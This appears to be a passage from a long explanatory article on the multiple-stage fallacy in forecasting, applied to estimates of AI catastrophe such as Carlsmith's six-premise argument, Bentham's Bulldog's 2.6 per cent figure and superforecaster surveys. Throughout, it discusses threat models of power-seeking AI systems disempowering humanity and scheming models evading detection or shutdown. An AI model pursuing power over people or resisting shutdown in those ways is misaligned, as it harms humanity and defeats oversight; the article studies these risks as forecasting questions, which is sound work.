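| Safeguards fail | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The product of the last column is 0.378. A forecaster who updates only halfway, using 0.6, 0.675 and 0.72, gets 0.29. The relative gap widens quickly as stages are added. With six stages, the product without updating is 0.05 and the true probability is 0.27. With ten, they are 0.006 and 0.17.

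In an extreme version from LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and AI, a jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. Someone who thinks the three cases are equally likely should assign a probability of 1/3 to drawing a hundred blue beans in a row. Multiplying 1/3 by itself a hundred times wrongly gives almost zero, because it ignores that the first bean reveals the colour of all the others.

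The forecaster can raise the second stage's probability from 0.60 to 0.75 without new evidence and without the double counting described earlier, because the higher figure applies only if alignment fails. If alignment succeeds, the probability is 0.375, so the overall probability is still 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.6. Alignment failure would give the forecaster information about the common factor, and the conditional probability uses that information only in the worlds where alignment fails.

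Now suppose the forecaster in the same example gets real evidence about the common factor, a research result that is three times as probable in a hard world as in an easy one. The three conditional probabilities become 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88, and the path probability rises to 0.55. The result should affect every stage, because it remains informative about the later stages even after we assume an alignment failure. But its effect shrinks from stage to stage, since the assumed failures have already made a hard world more likely. It multiplies the odds by 2 at the first stage, by 1.75 at the second and by about 1.4 at the third. Someone who used the factor of 2 at every stage would count part of the evidence twice and get a path probability of 0.59.

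### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman answers that he did use conditional probabilities. For example, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to consider how success at the early stages would affect the later ones. He thought it fairly unlikely that a simulation of him would cost too much to run, because a society that had got that far would very probably have cheap, powerful computers.

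Kaufman says he found no alternative route worth adding. He put physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, below 0.1 per cent. He is less comfortable about mid-range probabilities. His first estimate had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75 per cent, which he corrected in a later version. He denies having been a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

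Kaufman accepts that it is very hard to think as though one had already seen several surprising things happen, and he trusts staged predictions less because of this. He still prefers them to a single guess. He says two failures can't show whether the method helps or hurts in general, and he gives a common example where it does well. People predict what share of potential customers will complete a series of steps, known as a conversion funnel, by estimating a rate for each step and multiplying the rates. He thinks this works much better than estimating the overall rate directly, though he gives no figures.

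Conversion funnels may be a poor guide to forecasts about AI, however, because a business can measure each step. Suppose 1,000 people visit a website, half of them keen and half casual, and they complete each of three steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. About 600 complete the first step, 450 the second and 378 the third. The business records rates of 60, 75 and 84 per cent, the same numbers as in the table. It doesn't need to know about the two kinds of visitor, because the casual ones tend to drop out early and the later rates describe those who remain. An AI forecaster can't watch the unlikely worlds drop out, and so has to work out who or what would remain.

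### Whether there is a fallacy at all

Some LessWrong users object to the name. One of them jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is correct, and this user attributes the low answers to misusing it, by treating optional stages as required and by failing to imagine the world in which the earlier stages happened. Another user blames people's reluctance to give high probabilities. A forecaster who is uneasy going above 0.8 at any stage will always get a low final probability from ten stages, whatever the subject.

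Refusing to divide a forecast into stages doesn't remove the dependence between its parts. Nor does the dependence always make a later failure more likely. For example, a team developing an AI system might have dealt with three problems so far. If the team noticed each problem only after it appeared and then fixed it, there is less reason to think it will prevent the fourth. If the team prevented all three, or the system never had such problems, there is somewhat more hope for the fourth, even if the stakes are higher.

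We can illustrate this with the numbers from the common-factor example. Suppose that half of all teams are foresighted and prevent each problem with probability 0.9, while the rest do so with probability 0.3. Before seeing a team's record, a forecaster should give it a 0.6 chance of preventing its next problem. That chance rises to 0.88 if the team prevented its first three problems, and falls to 0.30 if it failed to prevent any of them. "The team solved its first three problems" is too vague to serve as a stage because it could describe either record.

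Pessimists can make the same mistake as sceptics. In a dialogue on LessWrong, one character argues that two dozen things may change as AI systems become more powerful than people, and that developers are very unlikely to handle them all at the first attempt. The other objects that 24 independent steps with a probability of 0.95 each give an overall probability of only 0.29, and that an overall probability of 0.9 would require about 0.996 at every step. She compares image generators, which had to learn what hands and birds look like and which colours go together. A critic could have presented these as separate obstacles, but the programs learned them all because the same ability to generalise helped with each. A commenter replies that developers improved image generators over many attempts, and that a bad picture does no great harm. This is an objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show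 that the 24 steps are independent.

### Do forecasters update too little?

An analyst argued on LessWrong in 2023 that people almost always underestimate how strongly the stages depend on one another. The analyst took probabilities from reviewers of a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who had divided the risk of an AI takeover into a series of premises, then converted them to log odds and calculated the correlations between stages across reviewers. Reviewers who gave a high probability at one stage tended to give high ones at others.

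The analyst suggests that general beliefs about the world lie behind these patterns. Someone who expects sudden change in many areas may think both that alignment will be hard and that misaligned systems could quickly take control. Someone who thinks incentives are powerful may expect companies both to build advanced AI and to deploy it unsafely. When forecasters assume that a stage they thought unlikely has happened, they should also revise the general belief behind their expectation. People tend to accept the assumed event without revising the belief.

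The analyst says the correlations deserve almost no trust as statistical evidence. The analyst left out one anonymous reviewer and fitted another reviewer's differently organised model to Carlsmith's stages. The simple significance test also wrongly treated the correlations as independent of one another. And because the correlations compare different people, they cannot show that any one of them updated too little. A reviewer who gave high probabilities at every stage may have conditioned perfectly and simply believe that catastrophe is hard to avoid.

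The pattern would still matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. If one reviewer gives 0.9 at each of three stages and another gives 0.3, averaging their figures at each stage and then multiplying yields 0.216, while multiplying each reviewer's figures first and then averaging yields 0.378. The reader's uncertainty about the reviewers works like uncertainty about whether the world is hard or easy.

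The analyst's second argument is about disagreement. People often estimate the stages of an AI catastrophe because somebody else considers it likely. If three stages that the forecaster doubted and the other person expected come true, the forecaster has reason to trust that person's view of the fourth, even without understanding it. The analyst compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, despite understanding Boeing no better than before.

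A theorem about logical inductors supports this argument. Logical inductors are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute. Suppose a reasonably fast procedure produces an endless list of statements consistent with the reasoner's axioms. If the reasoner assumes that the first *n* statements are true, its probability for the next one approaches 1 as *n* grows, however improbable the statements seemed individually and even if none follows from the others.

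The theorem describes the long run, but most trees have only a handful of stages. Suppose there is a 1 per cent probability that another forecaster is always right, and that otherwise each of their claims has an even chance of being true. After three correct claims, the probability that the next is correct has risen only from about 0.50 to 0.54. It reaches 0.70 after six and 0.96 after ten. How far to update over five stages therefore depends mainly on how much credit the forecaster deserved at the start, which can't be derived from the theorem.

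One commenter on the analysis goes too far in claiming at least a 90 per cent chance that anyone who multiplies six or more stages to get a tiny number has severely underestimated the true odds. The commenter supposes that even a very good forecaster has a 0.9 chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 0.8 for the second, and so on down to 0.5 for the sixth, which gives a product of about 0.08. But someone who has judged five conditional probabilities well is probably good at it, so the sixth figure should be higher than it would be for a forecaster with no known record. By not allowing for this, the commenter makes the same mistake they attribute to other forecasters. An overestimate at one stage can also make up for an underestimate at another.

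### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms on a five-stage estimate

These questions came up together in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and put the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6 per cent. He reached this figure by listing five things that might prevent this outcome.

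| What might prevent the catastrophe | Probability that it does | Probability that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI systems that could seize power | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary training makes the systems safe | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Other alignment methods work | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| People notice the danger and shut the systems down | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 0.20 | 0.80 |

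The catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. Liron Shapira raised the multiple-stage fallacy with Bentham's Bulldog in a February 2026 debate, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky popularized the term, accuses him of all three mistakes on Yudkowsky's list.

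Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge and says that he explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He also says that his case differs from Silver's, because Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three. Even if people build misaligned AI agents and get no warning of the danger, Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think it close to certain that everyone dies. Harms grants that Bentham's Bulldog isn't "obviously committing the most obvious sins", but replies that telling oneself to condition on the earlier stages doesn't guarantee that one has done it.

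Harms's evidence is a remark in the review that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. An outside view is an estimate from general experience that ignores the details of the case. Harms imagines someone who divides survival alongside superintelligence into a hundred single years, starting in 2026. Knowing little about 2093, this person gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving that year. Using the same estimate for every year implies a 63 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. Here, failing to update on earlier survival makes disaster look too likely. By 2093 in the example, humanity would already have survived superintelligence for 67 years, which is a strong reason to expect it to survive another.

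The example shows why outside views are dangerous inside a chain of conditions, but it doesn't show that Bentham's Bulldog updated too little. His 0.70 for other alignment methods may already be reduced to account for the failure of ordinary training. We could check by asking him how likely those methods would be to work if ordinary training had worked too. If he again answered 0.70, he would be treating the two stages as unrelated, although both depend on how hard alignment is.

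The effect of this mistake is also limited. Suppose that 0.30 is the right probability of failure for each of the two alignment stages judged on its own. If alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each approach fails with probability 0.5 when it is hard and 0.1 when it is easy, both fail with probability 0.13 instead of 0.09. The total then rises from 2.6 to 3.7 per cent. If the failure of one approach guaranteed the failure of the other, the total would be 8.6 per cent. Poor conditioning between these stages could therefore make the estimate more than three times too low, but it can't explain the whole gap between Bentham's Bulldog's estimate and the book's.

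Harms makes a stronger case when he accuses Bentham's Bulldog of using the same reasons twice. For ordinary training, the review relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. The next stage assumes that this has failed, yet the reasons for optimism there include directing the model's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. These methods should count for less in a world where they have already proved insufficient. If the remaining reasons supported a probability of only 0.40, the total would double to 5.2 per cent.

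Some reasons remain. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to help with alignment research, and hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's internal workings or detect its lies. Harms doubits that these would be enough, since people could notice that a system is scheming without knowing how to fix it. If the discovery leads people to stop building such systems, he adds, the benefit belongs to another stage. He suggests merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91 per cent chance of success. This leaves the total unchanged, because 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, but the forecaster now has to judge the combined claim directly. Anyone who would never have given 91 per cent as a direct estimate has a reason to reconsider the two 70 per cent estimates.

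Part of this criticism may rest on a misreading. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Harms's post, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, one reader argues that "RLHF" in the review meant current alignment methods in general. Harms concedes that he should have checked, and that much of his section on ordinary training may fail if the reader is right. Another commenter thinks the review didn't use the word consistently in that sense. The broader reading makes the first 70 per cent easier to defend, because more methods contribute to it, but it makes the second harder to defend, because if ordinary training fails, all those methods have failed and fewer are left for the next stage.

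Harms finds a similar overlap between never building dangerous AI and shutting it down after a warning. Bentham's Bulldog includes a global ban in the first stage, and the second also ends in a ban. The two bans would come at different times, so including both isn't double counting in itself. But if the world reaches the second stage, governments didn't ban the technology earlier, which suggests they are less willing or less able to do so. The forecaster has to weigh this against the alarm that a serious incident would cause. Harms thinks governments might respond to such an incident by taking over the research and racing one another.

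Harms also thinks 60 per cent is far too high for a successful shutdown. The AI has to frighten people, they have to notice and join forces against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He uses a calculation from the review against it, in which five steps with an 80 per cent chance each all succeed only about one time in three. But this calculation has the fault he is criticising, because it treats the steps as independent. An incident frightening enough to unite governments would be hard to miss, and governments that had defeated a dangerous AI would have a strong motive to ban it. For a total of 60 per cent, each step needs an average chance of about 90 per cent, given the steps before it. That may be too optimistic, but the number of steps doesn't prove that it is.

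Harms mentions other routes to catastrophe, including the deliberate misuse of AI, a gradual loss of human control, and a single hostile system among many safe ones. Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse a separate probability of 8 per cent, so omitting it from the 2.6 per cent is a mistake only if readers take that figure as the total risk. Omitting the lone hostile system is more serious. His estimates imply a 63 per cent chance that people build powerful AI and ordinary training works. If a rare hostile system still caused a catastrophe in 2 per cent of those cases, that alone would add 1.3 percentage points to the risk, about half the original estimate.

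The charge of middling probabilities is the hardest to test, because showing that Bentham's Bulldog hedges too much would require a record of how often events happen when he gives them 70 per cent, and Harms doesn't offer one. A pull towards the middle can also raise a path probability. If the true chance that ordinary training fails were 0.05, a cautious estimate of 0.30 would make that stage's probability six times too high. A long list of stages needn't produce a small probability either. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, a 2026 essay, a forecaster works through eleven claims that would each count against an AI catastrophe, and gets a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe because he finds several of them barely plausible. If all eleven stages simply multiply, that requires an average probability of about 0.92 per stage. His overall estimate is lower, at 17 per cent, because he gives weight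 to the much smaller estimates of superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a strong record.

Harms would replace the five stages with two, which are that people might not build superintelligence, and that if they do, things might turn out well anyway. This leaves less room for reusing a reason at a neighbouring stage. But the remaining judgement is no easier, and readers can't tell whether a forecaster is relying on good training, a timely shutdown or the limits of AI's power. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* adds that the argument for catastrophe does need several things to be true, and that conjunctive arguments can be unlikely even if many people misuse them. With Bentham's Bulldog's figures, the two-stage version again gives 2.6 per cent, from 0.9 for building superintelligence and about 0.029 for catastrophe if people build it. Harms thinks anyone who puts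 the second number below 5 per cent is overconfident or uninformed, mainly because he doesn't believe current training produces aligned systems. He calls this the disagreement least likely to be resolved.

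## How the choice of stages changes the answer

Harms's proposal to merge five stages into two would not change the final probability if forecasters were perfectly consistent, because the chain rule gives the same result however an outcome is divided into stages. But people judge each stage imperfectly, and their errors may not cancel. The same person can therefore reach quite different results by using more or fewer stages, or by listing the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe.

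### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced one of the most closely examined staged estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it:

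1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
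5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95 per cent).

The product is 0.051, which Carlsmith reports as about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 per cent, without new figures for the premises. He was unsure of the original numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

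Carlsmith warns that his estimate may suffer from all three mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. He adds that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to happen.

As a check, he restated the argument in an appendix with three premises. He gave 65 per cent to the first, as before, 35 per cent to alignment being much harder, and 20 per cent to deployed systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6 per cent. The 35 per cent is lower than the 40 per cent in the longer version because it does not assume strong incentives. The two figures are consistent if alignment has a 15 per cent chance of being much harder without such incentives, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

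Someone who is drawn towards 50 per cent at every stage should get a higher overall probability from three stages than from six. Carlsmith did not, but this is only weak evidence that he avoided the bias, because he deliberately made the versions agree and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He doubts that the exercise does much to prevent such errors.

He also calls his estimate a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, for example, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But the product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, since overestimating one of them can push it above the true figure.

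Nate Soares of MIRI published his review of the report, with Carlsmith's answers, as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. There Carlsmith says practically every story of this kind of catastrophe includes premises 4 to 6. The scenarios he left out are therefore mainly those in which people fail even though incentives are weak or alignment is easy. He doubts that these account for anything close to half of the risk. Even if they did account for half, the total would only double, to 10 per cent.

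### Other people's estimates of the same premises

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, estimated the probability of the same catastrophe. Their totals ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with a median of about 3 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, mainly because he put the probability that alignment is hard at 0.1 per cent and the probability of disempowerment at 0.5 per cent. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, his total would be 0.7 per cent.

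Reviewers could reach the same total while disagreeing sharply about the stages. Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2 per cent. Wallace gave a 10 per cent probability to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, but 95 per cent to high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. The anonymous reviewer gave the same two premises 90 per cent and 10 per cent.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the six premises probabilities whose product is 44 per cent, but put his total at 65 per cent. The reviewers did not have to calculate their totals from the premises. Only Kokotajlo and Soares raised the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares gave the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a total of 77 per cent. He guessed that the six premises would give him a lower total, and his quick estimates for them came to 69 per cent. He thinks the true figure is higher than either,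 partly because the premises exclude some scenarios.

In a larger test, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the premises. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023.

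| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Soares (quick estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Total stated separately | – | 1% | at least 77% |

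The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. They disagreed with him most about what would happen after AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage. Given that damage, they put the chance of total disempowerment at 5 per cent, and he put it at 40 per cent. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on the sixth premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. Multiplying the probabilities of the other five premises gives 0.5 per cent for the superforecasters and 5.4 per cent for Carlsmith.

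The superforecasters' stated total of 1 per cent is about five times the product of their medians, which is roughly 0.2 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the medians for different questions can come from different forecasters. The group also gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of 2.4 per cent. That figure covers a longer period and doesn't require all six premises, so it could be consistent with the 1 per cent total. Still, a reader could quote 0.2, 1 or 2.4 per cent as the superforecasters' view, depending on which questions they found most natural.

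Carlsmith has moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' views, because he found few of their written arguments persuasive and their record is less proven on long-term questions.

### Conditions for catastrophe or conditions for survival

Soares thinks the way Carlsmith divided the question made his total too low. He argues that forecasters who want to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step at around 50 per cent. With *n* steps that must all happen, this pulls the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two and suspects that the method produced it. The coincidence isn't strong evidence of this, since Carlsmith's six figures range from 40 to 95 per cent and he gives reasons for them.

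Carlsmith's appendix also phrases the argument positively, listing ways in which the catastrophe might not occur. Soares points out that any one of these is enough to prevent it. Survival is therefore disjunctive in both versions, and the same cautious 50 per cent at each step now raises the probability of survival to 63 in 64. Soares thinks survival is better described as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all go right. For example, he imagines someone who believes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the probability of survival is 22.5 per cent.

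A small calculation shows how much this choice could matter. Suppose a forecaster's considered belief is that catastrophe has a probability of 53 per cent. Whenever she answers a yes/no question, however, she moves a fifth of the way from her real belief towards 50 per cent. If she divides the question into equally likely steps, she gets these results:

| What she estimates | Resulting probability of catastrophe |
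|---|---|
| Catastrophe directly | 52% |
| Three conditions, all needed for catastrophe | 42% |
| Six conditions, all needed for catastrophe | 30% |
| Six conditions, all needed for survival | 73% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row. Shortening the list of stages reduces the error, but a forecaster who only shortens it won't see that a list for the opposite outcome would have produced an error in the other direction. Soares therefore wants forecasters to describe each outcome as a series of stages that must all happen, and then reconcile the two accounts.

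Carlsmith answers that the example about survival depends on whether humanity really needs all three conditions. If humanity is sure to survive when all three hold, and otherwise survives with probability *s*, its chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × *s*. This is 22.5 per cent only if *s* is zero. It rises to 61 per cent if *s* is 0.5, and to 92 per cent if *s* is 0.9. A list of conditions for survival can leave out routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's premises leave out some routes to catastrophe.

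He also thinks that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, a forecaster should separate the events and multiply their probabilities. In other cases a hidden factor connects the steps, and he would make that factor a premise. For Trump's nomination, the factor might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner, though the forecaster would still need a branch in which Trump won without being one. Carlsmith considers three premises close to the minimum for AI catastrophe, because the arrival of advanced AI, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope are separate claims, and people can reasonably be uncertain about each.

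Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a related objection in his review, comparing the problem to a strategy board game in which players aim for positions from which they are confident of winning. For AI, that means a position in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to ask whether a particular system or group of systems will disempower humanity, and Lifland thinks this makes it hard to account properly for the number of developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of deploying such a system, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would. Lifland's own estimate was 30 per cent from the six premises and 35 to 40 per cent for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

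Carlsmith replies that estimating the probability of a good future would involve too many other issues, including the misuse of well-aligned systems and dangers unrelated to AI. He agrees that a state in which nobody deploys such systems matters and that his report could have emphasised it more. Lifland answers that knowing which states would be stable is important even to someone interested only in obvious catastrophes.

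Much of this dispute about form comes from a disagreement about whether people can contain failures and learn from them. If they can, many failures can occur without a catastrophe. If a single failure is enough to destroy humanity, survival requires every developer to succeed every time, and Soares's description is natural. Soares doubts that AI systems will spend long at a level where they can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't kill everyone, and he expects governments to waste any warning they get. Carlsmith expects a severe but survivable incident to provoke bans and international action. He has some sympathy with Soares's first point, though, and was considering raising his figure for premise 5. Doubling it to 80 per cent would by itself raise his total to 10 per cent.

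### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

The same method can make the arrival of advanced AI look improbable. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders set a demanding standard. The AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of a human worker. They divide the question of whether such AI will arrive by 2043 into ten steps.

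| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become available at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
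| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. They consider even 3 per cent unlikely and say that a total above 10 per cent seems to require unreasonably high probabilities. Yet ten steps with a geometric mean of 79 per cent would give about 10 per cent, and the geometric mean of their own estimates is 58 per cent. A mean of 79 per cent may still be too high, but it is less extreme than the difference between 0.4 and 10 per cent suggests.

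Critics objected that the steps are strongly correlated. For instance, cheaper computation and a massive expansion of chip production are likely to go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree, but reply that their 46 per cent for chips and power already assumes success at the earlier steps and would be much lower otherwise. They also discuss the multiple-stage fallacy in the paper. Another critic asked why inventing algorithms for such powerful AI would not speed up the remaining research on software and hardware, and thought the later figures were too low to be conditional. The figures alone don't easily settle this, because someone whose instincts about the technology differ from the critic's could honestly give the same figures as conditional estimates.

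The critic's more specific objection concerns the last five steps, which together imply a 62 per cent chance that something derails progress. The first five steps have a joint probability of about 1 per cent. The critic argued that if they did all happen by 2043, they would most likely happen only shortly before the deadline, leaving little time for a derailment. One of the two authors replied that derailments happen before transformative AI and prevent it, rather than happening afterwards and undoing it.

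This reply makes the order of the steps important. If the 1 per cent is the probability of technical success in a world without derailments, multiplying it by the 38 per cent chance of avoiding them correctly gives 0.4 per cent. But the paper describes each probability as conditional on the steps before it. If the five technical steps have already succeeded, no war or depression stopped them, so the chance of having avoided derailment should be close to 100 per cent and the total close to 1 per cent. The total therefore differs by a factor of more than two and a half depending on whether the first five probabilities were estimated for a world without derailments. Listing the derailments first would have removed the ambiguity.

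None of this shows that people should forecast without stages. One forecaster who joined the debate over Carlsmith's report said he had used as many as four steps himself. In geopolitics, he said, people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic, and they raise their estimates too readily after a suggestive event such as a border clash. Asking what else would have to follow usually brings those estimates down. The two sides disagree in part about whether AI forecasts need the same correction.

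### Adding up overlapping routes

Listing many routes to an outcome can cause the reverse error. When any one of several events would be enough, a forecaster may add their probabilities, but this is correct only if no two of them can happen together. For two routes the general rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A,B)

Adding the probabilities of routes that can occur together counts the overlap more than once. Suppose five routes to a catastrophe each have a probability of 20 per cent. Adding them gives 100 per cent, which is too high. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If each has a probability of 35 per cent when alignment is hard and 5 per cent when it is easy, the two cases are equally likely, and the routes are independent within each case, the chance is 56 per cent. If all five always happen together or not at all, it is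 20 per cent.

A common factor therefore makes a disjunctive outcome less likely than it would be if the routes were independent, and a conjunctive outcome more likely. Someone who treats routes to catastrophe as independent when they share a factor will overestimate the risk. This mistake is harder to catch than a badly multiplied chain of stages, because people seldom write down a probability for each route. They usually just call the case disjunctive and rely on the number of routes to make the outcome seem likely.

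Slightly overestimating the probability of each route also inflates the total. If the five independent routes each had a probability of 10 per cent, the total would be 41 per cent, not 67. Assigning middling probabilities to every step can therefore make an outcome look too unlikely when it depends on clearing many obstacles, and too likely when any one of many routes could lead to it.

### Experiments on omitted and divided branches

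Psychologists have tested whether the layout of a tree changes the probabilities people assign. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches missing, and should have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems".

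| Branches left out | Share of "all other problems" if people had allowed for the omission | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The participants noticed only a fraction of what the missing branches covered and spread most of the missing probability over the branches they could see. For example, the share of failures they attributed to the battery rose from 26 to 43 per cent when the first set of branches was missing. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to omissions. In another comparison, splitting one branch into two increased the share of failures that people attributed to it.

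This is a reason to be careful with the extra percentage point or two that Carlsmith adds for scenarios outside his premises, which, like the mechanic's "all other problems", covers whatever the tree leaves out. Carlsmith wrote the tree himself and thought about what it left out, so he may have estimated that remainder better than people who were simply given a tree. His readers are more like the participants.

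Craig Fox and Robert Clemen tested the effect of dividing categories more generally in 2005. In five studies, people's probabilities leaned towards an equal share for each listed category, whatever the categories were. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect appeared both with separate events and with ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

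As a simple model, suppose that a person's answer is a weighted average, with 70 per cent of the weight on her real belief and 30 per cent on an equal split among the listed outcomes. Suppose also that she believes a catastrophe has a probability of 5 per cent. If the list has two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, she will answer 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 18.5 per cent. If catastrophe is one of six outcomes, she will answer 8.5 per cent. If someone then splits catastrophe into three kinds, making eight outcomes, her answers for the three will add up to about 15 per cent.

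Each stage of a scenario tree is usually a yes/no question, so an equal share is 50 per cent, and the experiments support Soares's claim about the pull towards the middle. But they did not measure it in a chain of conditional questions, and Fischhoff and his colleagues used a familiar machine whose failures people could in principle count. Analysts can guard against this pull by dividing the same question in more than one way and investigating any difference between the totals, as Soares did when he compared 77 with 69 per cent.

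### Doubt about the whole argument

All the estimates above assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument then provides only P(X|A), while the probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

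In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

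Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is probably too generous to the report. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into those in the background theory, the model built from it and the calculation. The probability that the argument is sound is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T means that the theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model is adequate for the purpose, and C that the calculation is correct. For Carlsmith's argument, the theory would include the claim that capable planning systems tend to seek power, the model would include his choice of premises, and the calculation would be the multiplication. The multiplication is easy to check, so most of the doubt has to come from the theory and the model.

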